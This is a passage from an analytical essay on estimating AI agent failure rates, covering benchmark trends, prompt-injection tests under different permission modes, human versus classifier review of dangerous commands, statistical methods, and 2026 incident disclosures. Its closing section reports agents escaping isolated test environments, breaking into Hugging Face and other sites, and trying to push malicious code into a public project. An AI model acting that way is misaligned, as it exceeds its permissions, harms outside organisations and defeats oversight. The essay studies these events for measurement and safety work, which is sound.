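OpenAI's latest results show the opposite pattern, with harmful behaviour falling faster than failures to complete the work. According to OpenAI, the score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, rose from 65.7% for Sol to 72.6% for Astra. The Next Web (2026) reported a rise from 37.3% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another benchmark. Failures therefore fell by 20% on the first benchmark and 33% on the second, while serious flags in the Codex replay fell by 53% and bad outcomes in the workplace test fell by 63% or more.

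Some of Astra's gain over Sol may only reverse an earlier decline, however, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although it rarely did. Overall, the evidence suggests that harmful failures on fixed tasks are becoming rarer, though unevenly, while consistency and the ability to recognise likely failures are improving more slowly than capability.

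### One model under different permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that compared deployment modes while keeping the model fixed. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. A prompt injection hides malicious instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than three times as often when it had full access to the computer (19.03%) as when a second model reviewed its actions (5.83%). Anthropic's own models did far better in both modes, but the designers of the attacks had optimised them against an earlier Claude model, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which makes Sol. Neither the design of the attacks nor Anthropic's commercial interest has much effect on the comparison of Sol with itself.

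People are much weaker reviewers than we assumed in the flight example. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 89% of the same commands.

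If users catch 90% of errors, removing the approval step multiplies the harm by ten. If they catch 13.6%, removing it raises the harm by only 16%. Replacing those users with a classifier that catches 89% of errors reduces the harm by about 87%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may be more careful. Even so, Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests.

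### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Companies sometimes change a product's permissions without changing its model, which allows a similar comparison on real work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. At first, Enterprise and API customers still had to turn it on themselves.

A simple comparison of manual approval and auto mode would be unreliable. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their most delicate work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, the harmful share would be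 lower there even if the true risk were the same.

Difference-in-differences avoids some of these problems by comparing changes rather than levels. Suppose an analyst knows how many harmful deletions occurred per million tasks in each group of plans, and both groups got a new model at about the time the default changed.

| Harmful deletions per million tasks | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
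| Plans with the new default | 40 | 28 | −12 |
| Plans with the old default | 30 | 27 | −3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −9 |

On the plans with the old default, deletions changed by −3 because of the new model and everything else that changed over the period. Subtracting that from −12 leaves −9 as the effect of the new default. A before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited auto mode with preventing three more deletions.

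The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the default had stayed in place. If they would instead have changed by the same percentage, the 10% improvement in the old-default plans implies that the other group would have gone from 40 to 36, and the effect would be −8. The two assumptions give similar results here, but the gap grows when the groups start far apart. An analyst can test the assumption by checking whether the groups moved together in the months before the change, although this cannot rule out a divergence that began in August.

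For the comparison to be valid, no other change can affect only one group at the same time. If large companies also improved their backups that autumn, the old-default group would have fewer harmful deletions for a reason unrelated to Claude Code, and auto mode would look less beneficial than it was. The types of customer on each plan and the way they report failures must also stay similar. The groups must not influence each other either, which could happen because an engineer who gets used to auto mode at home may turn it on at work.

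The −9 is the effect of changing the default, which is smaller than the effect of using auto mode because not everybody follows a default. Users who had already chosen a setting could keep it, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks turned off. If the change raised the share of tasks in auto mode by 60 percentage points more in one group than in the other, the effect per task that switched would be −9/0.6, or −15 per million. This assumes that the new default affected harm only by moving tasks into auto mode. The estimate also measures the effect of replacing a person's checks with a classifier's, which may be very different from the effect of having no checks.

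The reverse design keeps the permissions fixed and changes the model, for instance when some customers get a new model a month before others. This design needs a comparison group too. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. An analyst who compared only the month before a release with the month after could easily mistake such drift for an effect of the model.

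### How delegation grows in Claude Code

Changing the model can also change the deployment mode, even when a company leaves its permission settings alone. Users who get good results from a new model may stop checking each step and give it harder work.

The best data on this come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the one that sampled tool calls. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the agent never has to ask before acting. Among those with 750 sessions, over 40% did. Experience seems to lead people to delegate more, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it and may have trusted it more from the start. Some may also have taken a while to find the setting.

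Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the change was in the most ambitious uses. The increase was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected sharp jumps if autonomy depended only on model capability. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

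Smooth growth is good evidence against an immediate jump in delegation when a model comes out, but weak evidence against a slower effect. Suppose each release makes people willing to let the agent work 20% longer, but they take two months to find this out, and a new model arrives every two months. The trend would then be smooth even though the models caused all of it. A faster model can also finish the same work in less time, which would hide a jump in how much users delegate. The mix of users also seems to have an influence, since the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled and people returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

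Data from Anthropic's own staff suggest more directly that performance and delegation increase together. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models would explain both changes, but so would employees learning to write clearer instructions. The fall in interventions also doesn't show whether people had less to correct or were checking less closely.

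Permission settings can change autonomy much faster. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That figure comes from an article promoting the feature and isn't directly comparable with the length of the longest turns, but the change is much larger than their near doubling over three months.

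### Direct and total effects

Let H(model, delegation) be harm per task for a given model and a given level of delegation. Replacing an old model with a new one then has two different effects:

Direct effect = H(new, old delegation) − H(old, old delegation)

Total effect = H(new, delegation with the new model) − H(old, old delegation)

In the running example, harm starts at 245 units per million tasks, with 10% of tasks in acting mode. Suppose companies had the better models in the earlier year, and the only other change was in what they delegated as a result. The direct effect is the fall in harm to 196 units if the acting share stays at 10%. The total effect also depends on how far that share then rises.

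| Acting share with the new models | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no extra delegation) | −49 | −49 |
| 30% | −49 | +263 |
| 50% | −49 | +575 |

The total effect depends heavily on the invented figures, in which acting mode causes 40 times as much harm per task as advisory mode. With a smaller gap, more tasks could be delegated for the same total harm.

A company deciding whether to upgrade should look at the direct effect if it will keep its permissions as they are, and so should anyone who wants to know whether a developer's safety training worked. A regulator who wants to know whether releasing a model will increase harm needs the total effect, as does an insurer whose customers can change their settings. Neither effect includes the value of the extra work that agents do, which could justify some extra harm.

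Tests on fixed tasks measure only the direct effect, while incident records reflect the total effect along with everything else that changed. A new model can therefore do better in every replay even if incidents per task rise after its release.

A developer could measure both the direct and total effects of a new model by giving it to a random half of its customers, then locking permissions for some customers on each model and letting the rest change theirs. The difference between the models among customers with locked permissions is the direct effect, and the difference among the other customers is the total effect. Without such an experiment, an analyst might compare only fully auto-approved sessions before and after the release. That comparison would understate the new model's reliability if people began to auto-approve riskier tasks that they used to supervise.

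How carefully people check a model's work can change even when its permissions stay fixed. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. A user who still has to approve every command may read fewer of them once the model seems dependable. Researchers who report a direct effect should therefore specify whether they hold only the settings constant or also how carefully people check.

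### The precedent of risk compensation

Road-safety researchers have argued about the same problem since at least 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths. He thought drivers who felt better protected drove more dangerously, an effect known as risk compensation, and that this cancelled the benefit and put pedestrians at greater risk. A study of taxis in Munich found something similar with anti-lock brakes. Observers noticed riskier driving in cabs that had them, and those cabs were in about as many accidents as cabs that didn't. The brakes' total effect on accidents was therefore close to zero, even though their direct effect was good.

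People don't always compensate fully for safer technology by taking more risks. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found that greater belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign that drivers became more dangerous to others. The amount of compensation has to be measured for each technology, and it probably depends on whether people notice the improvement, as drivers can with better brakes at every traffic light but not with a stronger door until a crash.

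The main argument for counting extra delegation as an effect of the model is that it is foreseeable and often intended. Developers advertise how long their agents can work alone, and Anthropic promoted auto mode partly because it makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours. A regulator who ignored the extra delegation would underestimate the harm from a release, just as a road engineer would underestimate the harm from widening a road by assuming that drivers would keep to their old speed.

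The argument against blaming the model is that the people who deploy it decide how to use it. A company that gives an agent the password to its live database, without a backup, could have used the same model without taking that risk. Blaming the model might excuse the company and would penalise developers for making their products more dependable.

These arguments partly address different questions. Whether a release caused more delegation is a factual question, and if it did, the extra harm belongs in the total effect. Who should pay for that harm is a separate question. It can be the company that chose the permissions, the developer that encouraged the delegation, or both. The company can be responsible even if the release led it to delegate more.

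Users may be especially prone to overcompensation with AI agents because they see ordinary successes every day and almost never see a disaster. A model that completes twice as many hard tasks will seem much more trustworthy, even if it is just as likely as before to delete the wrong database. If people decide how much to delegate based on the successes they see, delegation could grow faster than the risk of serious failure falls.

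## Drawing conclusions when the denominator is missing

Few analysts can replay a company's logs or hold its customers' permissions fixed. Most have a count of incidents and a rough idea of how fast use has grown. That can be enough to show whether the failure rate rose or fell, because the direction depends on whether incidents grew faster than use, not on total use.

### Break-even growth

The change in a failure rate is the growth in incidents divided by the growth in exposure. In the running example, acting incidents rose 12-fold, from 1,000 to 12,000. The break-even growth in acting tasks is therefore also 12-fold, and the acting failure rate rose only if acting tasks grew by less than that.

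Suppose the analyst knows only that incidents grew 12-fold and that acting tasks grew between 5-fold and 30-fold. The failure rate then changed by a factor between 12/5 = 2.4 and 12/30 = 0.4. It may have more than doubled or fallen by 60%, so the analyst can't tell whether it rose or fell. To find out, the analyst only needs evidence that raises the lower bound on task growth above 12 or brings the upper bound below it. A company could help by saying whether its acting tasks grew more than 12-fold, without revealing how many there were.

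The break-even figure is uncertain. If the record held 10 acting incidents in the earlier year and 120 in the later one, chance alone would give the figure a 95% interval from about 6 to 23. Changes in reporting can also shift it. If acting incidents became 50% more likely to enter the record, a 12-fold rise in recorded incidents would reflect an eightfold rise in actual ones, and the break-even growth would fall from 12 to 8.

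A wide range for exposure can still support some conclusions. The table applies Kitagawa's formula to the running example with different guesses for the number of acting tasks, assuming the analyst knows the severities and the number of advisory tasks. The effects are in units of harm per million tasks.

| Growth in acting tasks | Change in acting failure rate | Mode effect | Within-mode effect |
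|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | × 2.4 | +503 | +482 |
| 12-fold | × 1 | +673 | −7 |
| 15-fold (true value) | × 0.8 | +702 | −127 |
| 30-fold | × 0.4 | +768 | −466 |

The within-mode effect could be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the analyst cannot tell whether the systems became more reliable. But the mode effect is large and positive throughout. Acting tasks grew at least 5-fold while advisory tasks grew 1.67-fold, so the share of tasks in the more harmful mode must have risen. This evidence could support a policy on permissions, but not a claim that models are getting worse.

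### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy for exposure distorts the trend in incident rates only if the fraction of exposure it captures changes. A constant fraction cancels out when rates are compared over time, just as a constant probability of reporting an incident does.

Suppose incidents grow 12-fold while downloads of agent tools grow 10-fold. Incidents per download then rise by 20%. But if each download also leads to 1.5 times as many tasks in which an agent acts, exposure has grown 15-fold and the failure rate per task has fallen by 20%. A 20% increase in tasks per download would be enough to cancel the apparent rise. Before relying on a proxy, an analyst should calculate this break-even change and ask whether a change that large is plausible, as it clearly is for tool downloads.

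Two proxies with opposite biases can be more useful than one that seems about right. The number of people who use agents probably grows more slowly than the number of acting tasks, because each person delegates more over time. The number of tokens that agents process probably grows faster, because tasks get longer. If users grew 5-fold and tokens 30-fold, acting tasks probably grew by something in between. If both proxies grew more than incidents did, the analyst could conclude that the failure rate fell without choosing between them. This works only if both guesses about bias are right. If a new model needed half as many tokens per task, for example, tokens could grow more slowly than acting tasks.

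### A framework for estimating both trends

Mengesha and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure. It starts with a monitoring question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For example, among software projects in which an agent can run commands, how many lose data each year because of a command the agent ran? The analyst therefore has to choose a denominator before looking at the counts.

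The next step is to estimate harm and exposure in two periods, with the best evidence available. The framework has four tiers:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of proxies.
3. A range from experts, where no public figures support even a rough estimate.
4. Abstention, where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

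The analyst then attaches an uncertainty factor to each of the four estimates. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double it. The framework treats each quantity as log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), which suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates might be wrong by a multiple. The simulation excludes any value for harm below the number of cases already recorded in an incident database.

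A computer draws random values for the four quantities many times. For each draw, it calculates whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell, and assigns the draw to a class.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

A draw is Unclassifiable if either trend is within about 5% of flat. The final step moves more weight into that class when the draws disagree about direction. For each trend, it compares the share of draws that show a rise with the share that show a fall, and subtracts the smaller from the larger. It then multiplies the two differences to get the total weight left for the four named classes. If 90% of draws show harm per exposure falling and 10% show it rising, and all of them show exposure rising, the named classes share 80% and Unclassifiable gets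 20%.

### The chatbot self-harm case

In their main worked case, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. They define exposure as all conversations in which American users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimate that these rose from about 4 million to 12 million. With uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gives 58.6% for Mitigating, 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

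Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure 3-fold, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.57, of its earlier level. The paper inverts the fraction, printing "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 0.55 is close to the 0.56 that the unrounded figures give, and the error does not affect the classification.

Before the final adjustment, the same inputs give about 82% Mitigating, 14% Escalating and 4% Unclassifiable, so most of the final 31.6% Unclassifiable comes from the adjustment rule. The chance that harm per conversation fell is about 84% on these inputs, not the 58.6% given for Mitigating. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 82% to a rise of about 73%.

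The inputs are a bigger problem. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure by assuming that 0.15% of the Americans using chatbots each week had a conversation of this kind. They estimated harm by multiplying those conversations by an assumed share of bad replies. Dividing harm by exposure gives back that share, which averages 60% for 2024 and 33% for 2025, so the estimated improvement depends almost entirely on the assumed quality of the replies. An error in the 0.15% cancels out if it is the same in both years.

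The assumed share of bad replies is 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The last two figures roughly match test results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), where the August version of GPT-5 scored 77% for compliance with the company's standards and the October version scored 91%. OpenAI warns that it chose these test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably much too high.

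That would not matter for the trend if real conversations were easier by a constant factor. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built a related set of tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Such a test can exaggerate progress. For example, if two equally good models each fail in a random 10% of conversations, independently of each other, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first will fail every time and the second about 10% of the time.

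Another result on the same OpenAI page suggests less progress. Mental health clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and found 52% fewer bad ones from the October model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The framework's inputs imply an 87% drop, from 60% to 8%. With the clinicians' figure, harm per conversation falls by about 19% to 29% between 2024 and 2025 instead of 44%, depending on whether the August model was closer to GPT-4o or to its successor. The simulation would then assign only 18% to 33% to Mitigating, and Unclassifiable would be the largest class.

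Some improvement is still likely. OpenAI also estimates that bad replies about self-harm became 65% rarer in real use after its autumn changes. But OpenAI is assessing its own product, and applying its figure to other companies' chatbots is a guess. Mengesha and colleagues note that OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so an error in that guess would matter more.

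Even if harm per conversation fell as much as Mengesha and colleagues estimate, total harm rose by two thirds, so a Mitigating trend can still warrant action. Yearly totals can also hide a reversal, as they acknowledge. 2025 as a whole looks worse than 2024, but their assumptions imply that harmful conversations fell from roughly 650,000 in July 2025 to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024.

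### A case with better data

The framework works better for driverless cars, where companies must report crashes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and the simulation puts Mitigating at 91%.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain. It was scaled up from the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry. One is its share of miles, 49%, and the other is its share of crash reports, 68%, which would equal its share of miles only if Waymo crashed as often per mile as its competitors. Using the 68% figure alone would put the industry's 2025 mileage at about 137 million, and the rate would have fallen only to about 7.5.

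The June 2025 change to US reporting rules also affects the count. If the mileage was 187 million, the new rule would have had to remove about 740 reports to create the whole apparent decline. If it was 137 million, removing about 270 would be enough. Only the larger number of removals seems implausible, so 91% confidence is too high.

The framework often cannot classify trends in deliberate misuse. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody counts the attempts that fail. Mengesha and colleagues therefore leave deepfake investment scams unclassified. They suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would make the trend Mitigating, but they have no figures to support that suspicion.

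### Running the framework once per mode

The self-harm case involves only advisory mode. When a monitoring question covers both modes, the framework can make a shift between them look like a change in reliability. The running example shows this if we ignore uncertainty for now.

| | Growth in incidents | Growth in tasks | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes together | 3.27-fold | 3-fold | Escalating |
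| Advisory mode | 1.33-fold | 1.67-fold | Mitigating |
| Acting mode | 12-fold | 15-fold | Mitigating |

An analyst can ask a separate monitoring question for each of the two modes, using the same risk event and timeframe. Each question needs its own estimates of harm and exposure. If approved actions are labeled separately, the analyst can ask a third question about them.

The exposures should be in the same unit, such as tasks, so that the analyst can also calculate each mode's share. Every simulated draw then contains every quantity needed for Kitagawa's formula except severity. Applying the formula to each draw gives one range for the mode effect and another for the within-mode effect.

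Splitting the question makes good exposure data more important. If the analyst treats 5-fold to 30-fold as the 95% range for growth in acting tasks, the simulation puts about 96% of the weight on Unclassifiable, even with exact incident counts. If the exposure estimates improve to an uncertainty factor of 1.5, as in the two worked cases, and the incident counts have a factor of 1.1, the Mitigating weight for acting mode is only 43%, although the true failure rate fell by 20%. With a factor of 1.1 for exposure as well, that weight rises to about 96%. Detecting a fall of that size therefore requires exposure figures accurate to about 10%.

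### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects but often do not know how many people took each drug. They use disproportionality analysis, which looks for combinations of drug and side effect that make up an unusually large share of the reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual calculations, which start from a table of four counts. The numbers here are invented.

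| Reports | Liver injury | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Liver injury makes up 10% of the reports about drug X (20 of 200) and 1% of the reports about other drugs (1,000 of 100,000), so the proportional reporting ratio is 10%/1% = 10. The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of percentages and is (20/180)/(1,000/99,000) = 11. A common rule flags a drug and reaction for review if the pair has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic, which measures departure from chance, of at least 4.

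The method's main weakness is that it measures the mix of reports, not the risk. Suppose a new coating stops drug X from causing stomach pain, which accounted for 100 of the 180 reports that didn't involve liver injury. Liver injury now makes up 20% of the drug's reports and the ratio doubles to 20, even though the drug is safer and its liver risk hasn't changed. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to read the individual reports and criticise studies that use such ratios to estimate how common a side effect is or to rank drugs by safety.

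Publicity also affects the ratios. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists news coverage, social media, lawsuits and regulatory action among the influences on what people report. A lawsuit about liver injury could raise the ratio for drug X by prompting more reports, even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

The same calculation works on AI incidents. In the 695 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues coded, people had no time to intervene in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy cases and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones. The proportional reporting ratio is (54/242)/(6/453), or about 17. If journalists are ten times as likely to cover a high-autonomy incident of any kind, the ratio stays the same, because this inflates 54 and 242 equally. The ratio would be misleading if journalists particularly liked stories in which people had no time to intervene.

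Disproportionality analysis is a good way to find failures typical of a product or deployment mode, but it cannot show whether those failures are becoming more common per task.

The rule for including incidents can also create a difference by itself. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the United States. If a crash counts as serious when either vehicle is towed, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way make up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. If it counts only when the other vehicle is towed, the ratio falls to 0.34. Fleet companies tow their own cars whenever the software cannot resume driving, even after slight damage. Two differences hold under every definition Jang tried. Driverless cars have smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one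 vehicle turns across another's path.

### From a share of reports to relative risk

An analyst who knows each group's share of users can learn something about risk from reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on a group's risk in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. Let β be the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, and let b be the largest factor by which its ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio. The group's risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. For example, if a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to harms is at most 25% above average, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

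Deployment modes can serve as the groups. In the later year of the running example, acting mode accounts for 50% of tasks and, under the unequal reporting assumed earlier, 1,200 of the 1,260 recorded incidents, or 95%. β is therefore 95%/50%, or 1.9. The record includes 10% of acting incidents and 7% of all incidents, so b is 10%/7%, or 1.43. The bound is 1.9/1.43, or 1.33, which equals the true relative risk, since acting tasks fail 80 times per million and tasks overall fail 60 times per million.

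In practice nobody would know b. An analyst who assumed that acting incidents were over-reported by at most 25% would get 1.52, which is too high. Stating the break-even value is safer. Acting tasks are riskier than average unless their incidents are more than 1.9 times as likely as the average incident to be recorded, and that much over-reporting is quite possible.

The method needs each deployment mode's share of tasks but not the total number of tasks, and companies may be more willing to publish shares than totals. Dai and colleagues tested it on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, where reports concern one system with a known population. They exclude catalogues of notable accidents, and the main AI incident databases are catalogues of this kind. A reporting system run by the maker of one coding agent would suit the method much better.

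### Quasi-induced exposure

Crash researchers can estimate exposure from the crashes themselves, using a method called quasi-induced exposure. They look at two-vehicle crashes with one responsible driver. If responsible drivers hit others at random, the innocent drivers are a random sample of the traffic. To get a group's relative crash risk, researchers divide its share of responsible drivers by its share of innocent ones. If young drivers cause 30% of these crashes and are the innocent party in 15%, their risk is twice the average.

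Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, used about 90,000 crashes to estimate how much teenagers drive before they get a licence, since there is no direct record of that mileage. Among innocent drivers, 1.2% of 16-year-olds and 1.7% of 17-year-olds had never held a licence. To check the assumption that innocent drivers are involved in crashes at random, they compared these drivers with innocent drivers in three-vehicle crashes, whose involvement should be even more a matter of chance. The two groups were similar in age, sex and race.

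The assumption does not always hold. *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions* (Zhang, Cai and Li, 2023) examined 114,666 crashes in Michigan and found that the mix of innocent drivers depended on what the responsible driver had done. Heavy vehicles were the innocent party in 12% of crashes caused by speeding, but in only 4% of those caused by a failure to yield. An analyst using the speeding crashes would estimate heavy vehicles' share of traffic to be three times as high as one using the failure-to-yield crashes.

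Jang applies the method to driverless cars, whose operators mostly do not publish mileage. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 0.121 times as often as they were hit from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. If driverless cars get hit from behind as often per mile as other cars, they cause about 88% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

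But driverless cars may get hit more often because they brake abruptly, which would make the ratio too low. To cancel the whole advantage, they would have to be hit about eight times as often per mile as human-driven cars, or about four times at the upper end of the interval. Goodall's earlier study found a fivefold difference for automated test cars, much of it due to city driving. The advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than 88%. Jang sees no sign of the bias, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were not stopped more often than usual. That is weak evidence, since a car that brakes hard may still be moving when it is hit from behind.

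The method also needs a trustworthy record of who hit whom. When Jang had a language model read the companies' own descriptions of the crashes, it identified only 7 of the 26 in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the contact data for the main estimate. Company accounts of AI incidents could similarly mislead someone classifying them.

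Quasi-induced exposure does not fit most AI incidents, because they have no innocent second party drawn at random from all AI use. When an agent deletes its user's files, the incident gives no information about what other agents were doing. The nearest equivalent would be an outside event that interrupts whatever AI tasks are running, such as a failure at a cloud provider. If an outage stopped 2,000 AI tasks and 1,000 of them were in acting mode, acting mode's share of use at the time would be about 50%. Acting mode accounts for two thirds of all incidents in the later year of the running example, so its relative risk would be 0.67/0.5, or 1.33.

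Counting the tasks that an outage interrupts would measure shares of running time rather than shares of tasks, because an outage is more likely to catch a task that runs for six hours than one that takes a minute. Weighting each interrupted task by the inverse of its usual length would reduce this bias. An outage at night would also catch too many unattended agents, and using several outages at different hours would reduce that bias. The provider would still have to publish what its outages interrupted, but this would reveal much less than a count of everything its customers' agents do.

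## The agent incidents disclosed in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed cases in which AI agents acted against outside people and organisations, mostly during tests or training. The disclosures came so close together that agents seemed to have become much more dangerous within a few months.

### The disclosures in order

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two technical reports followed in late August, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, gives their main figures. More than 1,200 agents coordinated on an improvised message board, and more than 700 of them took part in the attack.

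Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The incidents involved six test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs.

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a hacking test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The same day, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by Irregular, a security contractor.

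In September, OpenAI began to publish cases regularly. It released six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and its disclosure page had 19 by 16 October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 26 September, Mills (2026, *Scoop*) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Parekh (2026, *AI*), in a newsletter summary of the Axios article, adds that some came from deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave and others happened in the real world.

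### One incident or nineteen

AISI's count of 19 actions and OpenAI's count of 19 cases use different units, and the match is a coincidence. AISI counted every distinct action but stresses that they "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database records all 19 actions as a single incident. An analyst could also count the ten test runs in which they occurred. Under a strict definition, the number of incidents may be zero, because AISI has found no real-world harm from the actions, which makes them near misses.

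Other counts also depend on what counts as one incident. A single record in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers break-ins at Hugging Face and at least one other company. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes OpenAI agents that made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which could be counted as one incident or as over 15,000. The tens of thousands of episodes that Axios reported may be far fewer separate events if many of them belong to the same run.

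Several of the incidents also share a cause. All four of Anthropic's took place in tests built by Irregular, a contractor, and OpenAI's website break-in came from Irregular's tests too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the same mistake by Irregular, which left test systems connected to the internet, led to a case at Meta. Because one contractor's error exposed models from all three companies, a table of incidents by developer would make the failures look independent.

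The test run is the most useful unit for calculating a failure rate. In each run, an agent has one task and one set of permissions, and both AISI and Anthropic published how many runs they examined.

### Why so many cases surfaced after July

The date of a disclosure is a poor guide to when the failure happened. Anthropic's incidents go back to January, but the company found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search its old logs. It started the search on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed the incidents. Before the search, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the fact. The chance that such an incident would be recorded therefore jumped within days, for reasons unrelated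 to the models.

OpenAI's 19 cases show the same lag. Most happened in May or June. The four it added in mid-October all dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. Outsiders found some of the activity first. Fortune (2026) reported on data showing that the agents had reached 12 more websites than OpenAI had named.

Disclosure was also largely voluntary. OpenAI knew about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it, and later said it was similar to cases it had already shared. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which draws on an assessment from February and March 2026, includes two incidents that companies had shared only anonymously. So some developers knew of misbehaving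 agents before July but had not disclosed the cases under their own names. The new disclosure policy that OpenAI adopted in September affected the public record much as a new legal duty to report would have.

Sorting OpenAI's cases by when they happened removes the false surge after July but creates a misleading decline after June. Some of the decline may be real, since OpenAI twice paused training and tightened its controls, but more recent failures have also had less time to be discovered. Correcting for this is difficult because detection has become faster. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Kahn, whereas its monitoring flagged an escape on 20 September within 15 minutes, according to Parekh. An analyst who assumed that detection took as long in the autumn as in the spring would greatly overestimate the number of undiscovered cases.

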